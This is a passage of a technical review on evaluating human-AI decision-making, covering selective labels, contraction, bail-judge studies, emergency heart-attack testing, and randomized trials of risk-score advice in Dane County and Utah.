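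Stensrud and colleagues tried the instrument approach on resampled records of 13,011 deteriorating patients at 48 British hospitals. The decision was whether to admit a patient to intensive care within four hours, and the instrument was whether more or fewer beds than usual were occupied. Seven-day survival was 86 percent under the doctors' decisions. Estimated survival was 93 percent under the best rule based on age, sex and a severity score, and 97 percent under the superoptimal rule.

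It is hard to believe that better admission decisions could prevent more than three quarters of the deaths, as an increase in survival from 86 to 97 percent would imply. The 95 percent intervals were 40 to 100 percent for the ordinary rule and 77 to 100 percent for the superoptimal one, so neither estimate establishes an improvement. The true superoptimal rule is guaranteed to do no worse than the doctors, but a rule estimated from limited data could do worse.

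### Why the intention must come first

In records made before an AI was introduced, the treatment a patient received was also the one the doctor intended. Once a trial or an algorithm assigns treatment, the two can differ, and the records may not show what the doctor would have chosen. If she sees a recommendation first, the choice she reports may reflect the model's information as well as her own. The hospital therefore has to record her intention before she sees the recommendation or anyone acts on it.

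The doctor may still change her answers if she knows how the algorithm will use them. Suppose the doctor who is right one time in five learns that the hospital is reversing her choices and corrects her mistake. If the hospital keeps reversing her choices, patients' average gain falls from 1.2 to 0.3. Stensrud and colleagues suggest asking doctors what they would have chosen before seeing the study's results, but doctors may not be able to answer that accurately.

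*Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2026) argues that the problem gets worse when treatment involves a series of decisions. A doctor whom an algorithm keeps overruling has little reason to think carefully about what she would have done. Conventional trials of treatment sequences also don't record doctors' intentions. For example, one trial assigned treatments to 630 patients with chronic back pain at the start and again three months later, but didn't record what the physicians would have recommended.

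One proposed solution is to let the doctor make the decisions until an algorithm is expected to do better, then switch to the algorithm permanently. The timing of the switch can differ between patients. The algorithm uses the doctor's choices up to that point, but she doesn't need to keep stating what she would do after it takes over. The best rule of this kind is at least as good as leaving every decision to the doctor or to an algorithm that uses only recorded features.

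### What the information is worth

Passing a statistical test doesn't mean that the expert's information is valuable enough to change decisions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure its value by imagining an ideal decision maker who knows how every signal relates to the outcome. If R is the best average payoff this decision maker can achieve, the value that human decisions add to an AI's predictions is

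R(AI predictions and human decisions) − R(AI predictions)

In the group where half the patients had a disease, the ideal decision maker is right 50 percent of the time without the doctor's decisions and 80 percent of the time with them, so her decisions add 30 percentage points of accuracy. If 90 percent of the group had the disease, her decisions would add nothing by this measure. A patient she said no to would still have a 69 percent chance of having the disease, so the ideal decision maker would say yes to everyone.

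The value of an expert's answers also depends on how bad each kind of error is. For the 148 X-rays, adding a single radiologist's answers would gain at most one correct diagnosis if false alarms and missed cases were equally bad. If a false alarm were twice as bad as a missed case, following any of the three radiologists would be better than calling every image positive.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses the same calculation to check for private information. It adds people's unaided decisions to the model's features. If the best achievable payoff rises, people knew something useful that the features did not contain. In the paper's medical example, about whether to perform a biopsy, the "human" decisions came from rules applied to radiology reports, so the example demonstrates the method but does not measure what physicians know.

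An expert's decisions don't reveal everything she knows. A doctor may notice something but not act on it, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how sure she was. The calculation also requires the correct answer for every case. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), an earlier paper on the approach, notes that the result describes what an ideal decision maker could achieve. Real people may get much less from the same information.

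### Recovering the information from text

Some of what experts notice is missing from the data only because they wrote it in notes or reports that older models couldn't easily use. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to find statements in such text that add information to an existing prediction. In their medical test, an image model predicted heart problems from chest X-rays, and the language model read the radiologists' reports. Blood tests provided the correct answers, which therefore did not depend on the radiologists' opinions.

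Adding the extracted findings to the image model's predictions significantly improved on the best accuracy achievable with those predictions alone. The findings did about as well as a language model trained to predict the outcome directly from the report and the image model's prediction. Two physicians who reviewed a few cases mostly found the extracted findings sensible, though one noticed that the system had missed a patient's history of heart trouble.

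The study doesn't show whether the experts' advantage shrank, because it did not measure what their judgments would add once the model had the extracted findings. An analyst could find out by running the swapping test twice, matching patients first on the original features and then on the findings as well. If physicians could still tell matched patients apart in the second test, they would be using something that they had not written down or that the language model had missed.

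Even if the experts' advantage disappeared, the AI could not necessarily replace them, because its inputs may depend on their work. A radiology report contains a radiologist's interpretation, and a doctor's note may state her decision. If the hospital stopped paying for the doctor's examination, the model would no longer have her note.

The paper also tested whether people could use extracted information. In the experiment, 232 participants judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic after seeing the conversation and one group's verdict. Their accuracy was 49.8 percent with no further help and 60.9 percent with the signals the language model had extracted. It was only 48.2 percent with the prediction of a model trained directly on the task, although that prediction contained the most useful information.

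## Evidence from cases assigned by chance to different decision-makers

A judge's records don't show how the defendants he detained would have behaved if released, but another judge's records may help. In many courts a rota assigns cases to judges, so strict and lenient judges see much the same mix of defendants, including traits that nobody writes down. Lenient judges release some defendants of the kind that strict judges detain, and the court learns how they behave. The assignment of judges can then serve as an instrument, as bed occupancy did in the British study of intensive care.

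In a hypothetical example, a court randomly assigns 100 defendants to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 commit a crime before trial. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 do. Ignoring sampling error, both groups contain the same number of people who would offend if released. That number is between 18 and 28, because anywhere from none to all of the ten people the lenient judge detained might have offended. Since 12 of the people the strict judge released offended, between 6 and 16 of the 30 he detained would have offended if released, a rate of 20 to 53 percent. Using only the strict judge's own cases, that rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

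### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction for testing an algorithm with such data in their 2017 paper on selective labels. The analyst starts with the defendants the lenient judge released and has the algorithm detain more of them, riskiest first, until the detention rate matches the strict judge's. Suppose the algorithm sorts the lenient judge's 90 released defendants as follows.

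| Predicted risk | People the lenient judge released | Number who committed a crime |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 2 |
| Medium | 30 | 6 |
| High | 20 | 10 |

Detaining the 20 high-risk people leaves 70 free, as many as the strict judge released. Eight of these 70 committed a crime, compared with 12 of the 70 he released. Every outcome in this comparison was recorded. The strict judge's private information doesn't bias the comparison either, because the count of 12 already reflects whatever he noticed in court.

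The better result comes from a lenient judge followed by an algorithm, not from an algorithm alone, because the lenient judge chose the first ten people to detain. Suppose an algorithm working alone would have released four of those ten and detained four of the 70 instead, including one who offended. It would then have released 66 people who committed seven crimes and four people whose behaviour is unknown, for a total of 7 to 11 crimes, which is still fewer than 12. But if all four would have offended, the lenient judge's private information accounts for most of the apparent lead. Contraction is therefore most informative about an algorithm alone when the most lenient judge releases nearly everyone.

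### Bail in New York City

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied this reasoning to 758,027 bail decisions that New York City judges made between 2008 and 2013. They found that the additional people whom stricter judges detained came from across the range of predicted risk and were not simply the riskiest of those whom lenient judges released. In the constructed example, detaining 20 more people than the lenient judge does prevents six crimes if the strict judge chooses them and ten if the algorithm does.

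In one of their policy simulations, an algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without changing the detention rate, or cut detention by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. Such a policy also releases some people whom judges detained. Contraction cannot supply outcomes for these people, so the simulation estimates how they would have behaved by using the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. These figures are therefore more vulnerable than the contraction results to bias from information that only the judges had.

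Kleinberg and colleagues also examined that information directly. They trained a model to predict judges' decisions from the recorded features alone. The model copies a judge's habits but has no access to what she notices in court or her mood that day. Its decisions led to better results than the judges' own. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that the unrecorded influences on judges added more noise than useful information. This conclusion is about the net effect, so some judges may still know something useful about some defendants.

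An algorithm may also look better only because the judges were pursuing a different aim. A judge might accept more missed court dates to prevent violence, or to avoid detaining one racial group more than another. Kleinberg and colleagues found that crime fell in every category under the algorithm, including violent crime, and that the algorithm could do this while reducing racial disparities. They could not check aims that the data don't measure, such as keeping a parent at home with a child.

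### Decisions that no private information could justify

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) studies judges one at a time and asks whether any private information could explain a particular judge's decisions. Comparing an algorithm with all judges together requires strong assumptions. Rambachan notes in the 2022 working paper that this pooled comparison assumes judges have the same priorities and the same private information, and apply those priorities equally to every kind of defendant.

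Suppose a judge thinks detention is worthwhile when a defendant's risk of missing court is above 30 percent. She may know anything about each defendant that the data omit. If she uses what she knows correctly, any group of people she released must miss court at an average rate of at most 30 percent, and any group she detained would have missed it at an average rate of at least 30 percent. The analyst doesn't know her threshold, but if she decides this way, a single threshold must fit all her decisions.

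Now suppose that 40 percent of the defendants she released with a history of missed court dates failed to return. Lenient judges' results imply that at most 25 percent of the first-time defendants she detained would have done so. No threshold can be both at least 40 and at most 25 percent. Whatever she saw in court, she could have done better by detaining more of the first group and releasing more of the second. Rambachan proves, for a broad class of preferences, that a judge's decisions can be consistent with accurate predictions only if

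highest failure rate in any released group ≤ lowest upper limit on the failure rate in any detained group

If this condition holds, some form of private information could explain the decisions. If it fails, none could.

The test needs both the lenient judges and an assumption about preferences. Without the lenient judges, the upper limit for every detained group would be 100 percent, and the data could never rule out that the judge had detained the right people. If she could set a separate threshold for every kind of record, she might tolerate a 40 percent risk in one group and only 25 percent in another, and that difference would not show a mistake. Rambachan therefore allows the threshold to depend on only a few features and repeats the test with different sets of them: no features, race alone, race and age, and race and whether the charge is a felony.

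In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) applied the test to the 25 busiest judges in their sample, who had heard 243,118 cases. Even a coarse description of each defendant would have produced 134,062 types with about four cases each, so they sorted defendants into ten bands of predicted risk, using a model trained on people whom other judges had released. At least 20 percent of the judges failed the test, and this finding held under a range of assumptions about preferences. Those who failed responded too little to the difference in risk between defendants at the two ends of the scale.

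The 20 percent is a minimum because the limits are too wide to reveal every mistake. A judge can also fail the test without mispredicting anything. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, missing from the data, that make a defendant more likely to miss court but also make detention more harmful. Releasing that defendant may be a reasonable choice that looks like a mistake.

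### Judges who override an algorithm

The New York studies compared judges with an algorithm the judges had not seen. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, study judges who received an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain.

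A judge who overrides the algorithm may disagree with it about who is risky or may just want to detain more people. To separate these two reasons, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's release rate. They measure the misconduct rate, which is the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested again.

The algorithm would release everyone whose score is below some cutoff, including people whom judges detained, so its misconduct rate can't be calculated directly from the records. Angelova and colleagues estimate it by plotting, for defendants below the cutoff, each judge's misconduct rate against the share of them the judge released. They then extend the line through these points to a release rate of 100 percent. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so at low cutoffs the line doesn't have to extend far.

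Angelova and colleagues find that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. In their 2023 working paper, they estimate that overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The 90 percent figure depends on chance assignment. With only the best and worst possible outcomes assumed for detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. When they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best and worst outcomes for the remaining defendants, the share was at least 87 percent.

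The working paper also reports that 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, but this is less certain. Judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those released committed misconduct. The extended line puts the rate at 14.7 percent if judges had released everyone. By a rough calculation, the people they detained would then have had a rate of only about 9 percent, although they tended to have higher risk scores. An alternative curve in the paper gives 13.5 percent for everyone, which would mean an implausibly low rate of about 2 percent for the detained. Raising the main estimate by its standard error of one point would put the detained at about 15 percent, close to the rate for the released. The average judge may therefore do about as well as random release, not worse.

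### What sets the better judges apart

Angelova and colleagues split the judges into two groups by skill. They classed a judge as high-skill if the estimated probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm was below 90 percent. This definition is generous, but the high-skill group's average misconduct rate was still 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's, while the other group's was 3.5 points higher.

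The high-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the recorded features in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using those features, as Kleinberg and colleagues had done in New York, and the two models performed almost identically. But the high-skill judges did better than the model trained on their decisions, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. The difference in performance therefore probably lies in how the judges used information the algorithm didn't have.

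Some of that information is visible in the reports the judges received. Low-skill judges were more likely than high-skill judges to detain people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which is a good predictor of misconduct. They gave too little weight to warnings that do predict it, such as a note that the defendant posed a threat to others. They also reacted to irrelevant events. After they handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges showed no such change.

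Experience, gender, race and political affiliation did not predict whether a judge was in the high-skill or low-skill group. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. In a survey, low-skill judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while high-skill judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money.

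The judges' private information in this court came less from courtroom impressions than one might expect, because they usually made up their minds from the written report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. A newer model could read much of the same report, so a better algorithm might eliminate the better judges' advantage. Even with only the original model's inputs, a more complex model outperformed 95 percent of the judges.

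### Testing for heart attacks

Emergency patients don't choose which staff are on duty when they arrive, and some shifts test for heart attack more than others. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) used this variation to check whether doctors were right to leave some high-risk patients untested.

Outcomes among untested patients also provide evidence, because someone whose heart attack goes unnoticed may return with complications or die. Clinical guidelines suggest considering a test when the risk of such an event within 30 days is above 2 percent. Among untested patients in the highest band of predicted risk, 15.6 percent had such an event. If doctors had left these patients untested because of reassuring signs that the model couldn't see, the rate should have been low.

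The doctors might still have recognised the danger but judged the patients too frail for treatment. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reason that a doctor who suspected a heart attack would at least have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless, so they looked at high-risk patients who had received neither an ECG nor a definitive test. Of these, 4.3 percent had an adverse event, a lower rate than among all high-risk untested patients but still above the threshold. So the doctors had useful private information, but they also missed patients who needed testing.

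The comparison between shifts supports this. On average, patients who arrived during high-testing shifts did no better than others. But among patients with the highest predicted risk, mortality over the following year was about 2.5 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest, a reduction of roughly a third. Doctors also tested many patients who had little to gain. By the study's estimate, 62 percent of tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved.

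### Whether assignment is random and affects only the decision

These designs all require decision-makers to receive comparable cases. Courts don't assign cases at random across a whole city, so researchers compare judges who worked in the same courtroom on the same kind of shift in the same month. They then check whether recorded features differ between strict and lenient judges' cases. These checks can't rule out differences in unrecorded features, but judges on a rota have little opportunity to choose their defendants. In the emergency study, patients on high-testing shifts had higher predicted risk, by 0.007 standard deviations for a typical difference in testing, which is too little to matter much.

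It is harder to be sure that the decision-maker affects the outcome only through the decision being studied. A bail judge also sets conditions for release. In Angelova and colleagues' data, the high-skill judges were 12.8 percentage points more likely to require supervision and 9.3 points more likely to impose conditions related to drugs or alcohol. If supervision prevents misconduct, it may account for some of these judges' apparent skill at predicting it. They would still deserve credit for the lower misconduct, but it would not show that they knew which defendants were dangerous.

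The emergency study has a similar problem. In one example from the paper, a high-risk patient's chance of being tested was 16.8 percent on the lowest-testing shifts and 19.9 percent on the highest. If a gap of that size explained the whole fall in mortality, about four in five of the additional tests would have prevented a death within a year. That cannot be right, because even in the riskiest tenth of tested patients, only about 55 percent of tests led to treatment. Sampling error may explain part of the discrepancy, and another estimate in the paper implies larger differences between shifts. High-testing teams may also have given these patients better care in other ways. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that generally better care should have helped other patients too, and it did not. But careful staff may make the most difference to the sickest patients.

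### Monotonicity and differences in skill

Monotonicity means that a stricter judge detains everyone a lenient one would. Analysts commonly rely on it to learn about marginal defendants, those whom a lenient judge releases and a strict one detains. In the constructed example, the lenient judge released 20 more people than the strict judge, and there were six more crimes. If monotonicity holds, there are 20 marginal defendants, and their crime rate is 30 percent.

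Now suppose the strict judge is poor at predicting who will offend. Given the lenient judge's 100 defendants, he would release five of the ten people she detained, all five of whom would offend, and detain 25 of the 90 she released. He still releases 70 people. If 12 of them offend, the 25 must include 11 offenders, because 18 − 11 + 5 = 12. The crime rate among people whom only he would detain is therefore 44 percent, and the 30 percent figure does not describe any actual group.

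Differences in skill make such reversals likely. A lenient but perceptive judge detains a few dangerous people, some of whom a stricter but less perceptive judge may mistake for safe and release. David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu raised this problem in a 2022 study of radiologists, who differ in both how accurately they read images and how readily they diagnose disease. For bail, Angelova and colleagues explain that monotonicity in effect requires all judges to be equally good at predicting misconduct.

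Their data contradict monotonicity. Under monotonicity, judges with the same release rate should have the same misconduct rate, and more lenient judges should have higher misconduct rates. But among judges with the same release rate, misconduct rates near the top of the range were 6.6 percentage points higher than those near the bottom, and more lenient judges did not have higher misconduct rates overall.

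One response is to use methods that don't need monotonicity. The range of 6 to 16 would-be offenders among the strict judge's detained defendants depends only on chance assignment and simple counting, and Rambachan's test uses bounds of the same kind. The contraction result of 8 crimes against 12 is also valid without monotonicity. But if judges differ in skill, contraction can't separate the algorithm's contribution to that gap from that of the lenient judge who made the first ten choices.

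Angelova and colleagues' extended line is another way to handle the problem. Skill makes no difference when a judge releases everyone, so all judges would have the same misconduct rate at a release rate of 100 percent. The method requires only the average trend towards that point. Its estimate could still be wrong if the trend bends where there are few judges, or if the most lenient judges are unusually skilled. Angelova and colleagues find high-skill judges across the whole range of release rates, which makes the second possibility less worrying. Other researchers model skill and leniency together, which requires stronger assumptions about how people decide.

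### Which systems the studies compare

| Study | Systems compared | Not measured |
|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Judges alone and an algorithm, which in contraction follows a lenient judge | Judges with advice |
| Rambachan | Judges alone, an algorithm alone, and an algorithm that decides only some cases | Judges with advice |
| Angelova and colleagues | Judges with advice and an algorithm alone | Judges alone |
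| Mullainathan and Obermeyer | Doctors alone, with the model used to find their errors | Doctors with advice |

In the 2022 working paper, Rambachan comes closest to testing complementarity by simulating what would happen if an algorithm took over from judges who had failed the test. On a measure combining missed court dates and detentions, letting the algorithm decide only the cases at the two ends of the risk scale, where the judges' mistakes occurred, never did worse than the judges and did up to 20 percent better. Letting it decide every case did up to 25 percent worse than the judges under some weightings of the two harms. Under those weightings, dividing the cases between the judges and the algorithm did better than the algorithm alone and at least as well as the judges alone.

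These simulations assume the worst outcomes for defendants whom the algorithm would release but the judges had detained. This makes the algorithm look worse without affecting the judges' results, which are recorded, so full automation may not actually be worse. The simulation of the division of labour, a form of deferral, also assumes that judges' behaviour stays the same.

Angelova and colleagues' results suggest letting only the better judges override the algorithm, instead of deciding case by case whether the judge or the algorithm should decide. Judges' performance relative to the algorithm was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.64 between the first and second halves of their cases after allowing for noise. But the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify the better ones reliably.

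The study found that 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm, but complementarity also requires that these judges do better with the algorithm's advice than without it. Every judge in the data saw the risk scores, so chance assignment of judges cannot show whether the advice helped. Testing that requires varying the advice itself, as Ben-Michael and colleagues do in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin.

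## Randomized trials of AI advice

A court can find out whether AI advice helps its judges by showing them the AI's recommendation in a random selection of cases and withholding it in the rest. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) worked out how to analyse such a trial. The court randomizes only the advice, so the judge still decides every case and can use anything she notices in court. Because the cases are assigned at random, her private information doesn't differ systematically between the two groups and can't bias the comparison.

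The method rests on three assumptions. The first is that, apart from recorded features that the analyst can adjust for, nothing related to the defendant's behaviour or the judge's decision determines which cases come with advice. The second is that every case has some chance of coming with advice and some chance of coming without. Randomization guarantees both. The third is that advice affects the outcome only through the decision. A defendant whom the judge would release either way must behave the same whether or not the judge saw the recommendation. This would fail if the judge told defendants that an algorithm had rated them dangerous and the warning changed how they behaved.

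The method also assumes that advice in one case doesn't change decisions in others. It needs no assumption about why the judge decided as she did, so there is no Γ to choose.

### Why the difference in errors is known

Ben-Michael and colleagues judge each decision by what the defendant would do if released. A false negative is a release followed by a new arrest, and a false positive is bail for someone who would not have been arrested again if released. Because of selective labels, the court sees every false negative but no false positives.

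Randomization gets around this. The two groups of cases contain the same share of people who would have no new arrest if released, apart from sampling error. In each group, the judge either releases these people (true negatives) or imposes bail on them (false positives), so

false positives + true negatives = the same total in both groups

If advice increases true negatives by some amount, it must reduce false positives by the same amount. True negatives are recorded, so the change in false positives can be calculated from them.

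In a constructed example, the judge releases 750 of every 1,000 defendants when she sees the AI's advice, and police rearrest 150 of them. Without the advice, she releases 740 of every 1,000, and police rearrest 155. Let G be the unknown number of defendants per 1,000 who would not be rearrested if released.

| Per 1,000 cases | With advice | Without advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives | 150 | 155 | −5 |
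| True negatives | 600 | 585 | +15 |
| False positives | G − 600 | G − 585 | −15 |
| All errors | G − 450 | G − 430 | −20 |

G cancels when one error rate is subtracted from the other, so advice reduces the error rate by 2 percentage points. But G could be anything from 600 to 845, so the judge's error rate is between 15 and 39.5 percent with advice, and between 17 and 41.5 percent without it.

If a false positive is w times as bad as a false negative, advice changes the loss per 1,000 cases by −5 − 15w. Advice reduces both kinds of error here, so it helps at any w. When advice reduces one kind and increases the other, which system is better depends on w, and the analyst can report the range of w over which each system has the lower estimated loss.

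### Why the AI alone can only be bounded

The trial has no group in which the AI decides. The AI's recommendation is known for every case, but the outcome is missing for people whom the AI would release but the judge did not release. Suppose the constructed cases divide as follows.

| AI's recommendation | Released without advice | Of whom rearrested | Released with advice | Of whom rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
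| Release (660 cases) | 600 | 100 | 630 | 104 |
| Bail (340 cases) | 140 | 55 | 120 | 46 |

The AI and the unaided judge disagree about 200 people. The judge released 140 people whom the AI would not have released. Of these, 55 had a new arrest and 85 did not, so the AI would have made 30 more errors than she did. She imposed bail on the other 60, whom the AI would have released. If none of them would have had a new arrest, the AI would have made 60 fewer errors on them than the judge, and if all of them would have, it would have made 60 more. Overall, the AI could have made anywhere from 30 fewer errors than the judge to 90 more.

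The cases with advice narrow this range. In those cases, the judge released 630 of the 660 people whom the AI would release, of whom 104 had a new arrest and 526 did not. Because the groups are alike, the 660 in the other group must also include at least 104 who would have a new arrest if released and at least 526 who would not. That leaves the outcomes of 30 people unknown instead of 60, so the AI alone makes between 22 fewer and 38 more errors than the unaided judge.

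The judge with advice makes 20 fewer errors per 1,000 than the unaided judge. The AI alone makes between 2 fewer errors and 58 more than the judge with advice, so this trial just fails to establish complementarity. A third group in which the AI decides would show whether the AI makes more errors than the judge with advice, but a court may not have the legal power to include one. Without that group, the range is narrow only if the judge releases most of the people whom the AI would release.

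### What the design allows in medicine

In medical screening, outcomes are missing for patients who are not called back. Suppose a hospital randomizes whether radiologists see an AI's reading of a scan, and only patients they call back have a biopsy. The hospital then knows about false alarms but not about every missed cancer. Since equally many patients have cancer in both groups, each additional cancer found with advice is one fewer missed. The trial therefore gives the difference in performance between radiologists with and without advice, but only a range for the performance of the AI alone. If every patient had a definitive test, the hospital could measure all three systems directly.

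If a hospital randomizes whether doctors see an AI's recommendation about a drug, it can compare patients' average health in the two groups without classifying any decision as right or wrong. This comparison measures the total effect of the advice, even if part of that effect comes from patients taking their pills more reliably when they hear that an AI agreed with the doctor. But the hospital can only estimate a range for what average health would be if the AI decided alone, because it can't observe how patients would have fared under the AI's choice when the doctor chose differently.

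### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the person can leave on a signature bond, a promise to return to court, or must first deposit cash bail. In half the cases, those with even case numbers, court staff gave the judge a printout of the Public Safety Assessment. The assessment uses a points system based on age and criminal history to rate the risks of missing court, of a new crime and of a new violent crime, and it comes with a recommendation. The judge also had a police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes heard from lawyers about the person's job and family. The researchers' data did not include this information.

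The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, 943 without the score and 948 with it. Ben-Michael and colleagues report how often the judge and the score agreed.

| Judge's decision and score's recommendation | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge signature bond, score cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge cash bail, score signature bond | 89 | 70 |

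The judge's agreement with the score rose from 69.9 to 75.5 percent (an increase of 5.6 points, with a standard error of 2.0), so the judge took some notice of it. But accuracy did not change significantly, either overall or among men, women, white or non-white defendants.

Imai and colleagues published a slightly earlier version of the data, which lets readers do the subtraction by hand. The judge gave 705 signature bonds in each group, and 211 of these people had a new arrest in the group without the score, compared with 202 in the group with it. That implies a fall in the error rate of 1.7 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 5.5. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjust for recorded features and call their estimates relatively precise. Even so, a trial of this size could easily miss a real benefit. Without such adjustment, a trial would need about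 25,000 cases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point improvement.

The score alone would have produced more false positives, meaning unnecessary cash bail, than the judge did. The table suggests why the data can show this despite the missing outcomes. Without seeing the score, the judge released 195 people for whom the score recommended cash bail, and imposed cash bail on 89 for whom it recommended release. In the best case for the score, none of the 89 would have had a new arrest. The score would still produce more false positives if at least 90 of the 195 had no new arrest, and about 70 percent of all the people the judge released had none.

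For false negatives, the difference between the score and the judge was generally not significant. The data favoured the judge overall if a false positive was at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative, and did not favour the score alone at any relative weight from 0.01 to 100. The judge with the score beat the score alone in avoiding unnecessary bail but did not detectably beat the unaided judge, so the trial gives no evidence of complementarity.

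Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the score's inputs to Llama3, an open language model from Meta, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It produced substantially more false positives than the judge in every subgroup, but the difference in false negatives was generally not significant. This result doesn't show how a current model with the full file would do. The comparison was already in the October 2024 version of the paper, and current models are far more capable. Llama3 also saw only the score's inputs, not the police account that the judge had read.

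### The final results and their limits

The 2025 paper used interim data from about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the final results. The score moved decisions modestly in the direction of its recommendations. Among people with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, for example, 45 percent received a signature bond in cases with the score, compared with 58 percent in cases without it. But 28 percent of people had a new arrest in cases with the score and 27 percent in cases without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness also did not change significantly.

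Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The score may have predicted risk poorly, since people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low ones. And bail itself may have made little difference. They estimate that it would change the behaviour of only about 5 percent of arrested people. (This estimate needs stronger assumptions than the trial does, because nobody randomized bail.)

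If bail rarely changes behaviour, the records of people who received it are a good guide to how they would have behaved without it. In the interim data, 53 of the 238 people given cash bail without the score had a new arrest. Even if everyone whom bail deters were among those 238, only about 42 percent of the 238 would have had a new arrest if released. If both kinds of error count equally, releasing everyone would then have produced fewer errors than the judge did. The judge probably did not see a needless bail payment and a new crime as equally bad, so an error rate with equal weights may be a poor measure of how well she did her job.

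In this design, the same judge saw the score in some cases and not in others. She could have learned what scores typical defendants get and applied that knowledge in cases where she wasn't shown the score, which would make the advice look less useful than it was. Ben-Michael and colleagues use only each person's first arrest, which stops a judge from remembering a defendant's earlier score but not from learning how defendants are generally scored. Randomizing judges instead of cases would avoid the problem, but that requires many judges, and Dane County has few.

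The assumption that the score worked only through the bail decision is also questionable. Danser and colleagues report that prosecutors and defence lawyers saw the score whenever the judge did. A lawyer who saw a high score might have urged a client not to miss court. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that the score might also have influenced other conditions of release, such as monitoring, which could affect behaviour.

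### The same score in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial of the Public Safety Assessment, with 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Utah judges decide on pretrial release from the file, without a hearing, so defendants cannot know whether the judge saw the score. The judges were much harsher than the judge in Dane County and also harsher than the score.

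The paper does not focus on error rates, but its counts allow the same subtraction.

| Share of all cases | Dane County, without score | Dane County, with score | Utah, without score | Utah, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| False negatives | 22.4% | 21.3% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| True negatives | 52.4% | 53.1% | 16.1% | 20.6% |

In Utah, false negatives rose by about 0.8 points and false positives fell by about 4.5, so the error rate fell by about 3.6 points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 1.9 to 5.3. On these figures, the advice helped unless a false negative is more than about five times as bad as a false positive. This fits the paper's finding that the case for showing the score gets stronger the more harmful cash bail is assumed to be.

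For complementarity, judges who see the score must outperform the score alone as well as unaided judges. Judges who had seen the score imposed cash bail on about 2,200 people who would have been released based on the score alone. If both types of error count equally, the score alone would have made fewer errors than these judges unless nearly half of those people would have had a new arrest if released. After the cash bail decision, 14.8 percent of them had a new arrest, compared with 11.8 percent of people for whom the judge's decision and the score both favored release. The score alone would therefore have been more accurate than the judges who used it, unless cash bail prevented a great many crimes.

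The two trials also show how much the effect of advice depends on who receives it. In Dane County, the score was harsher than the judge and made no detectable difference to accuracy. In Utah, it was more lenient than the judges and moved them towards release. A result from one court is therefore weak evidence about another, and Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) agree in *Reply to the discussants of “Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making”* that the question needs to be studied at more sites.

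### When to show the advice

A trial can also show which cases benefit from advice. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate the change in errors for each combination of risk scores and look for the rule that would reduce errors most. In Dane County, the best rule showed the score only for people with the violence flag and fairly high scores for missing court and new crimes. Compared with never showing the score, this rule would have reduced the error rate by only about one percentage point.

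They also ask when a judge should defer to the AI's recommendation. Here the AI's results are known only within a range, so their rule is to follow the AI only if doing so would reduce errors even in the worst case. The rule selected a similar group of high-risk cases, with a worst-case gain of 0.4 percentage points.

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, study the same choice when there is a limit on how often people can receive advice. They define the value of showing it in a given kind of case as

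V(X) = error rate without advice − error rate with advice

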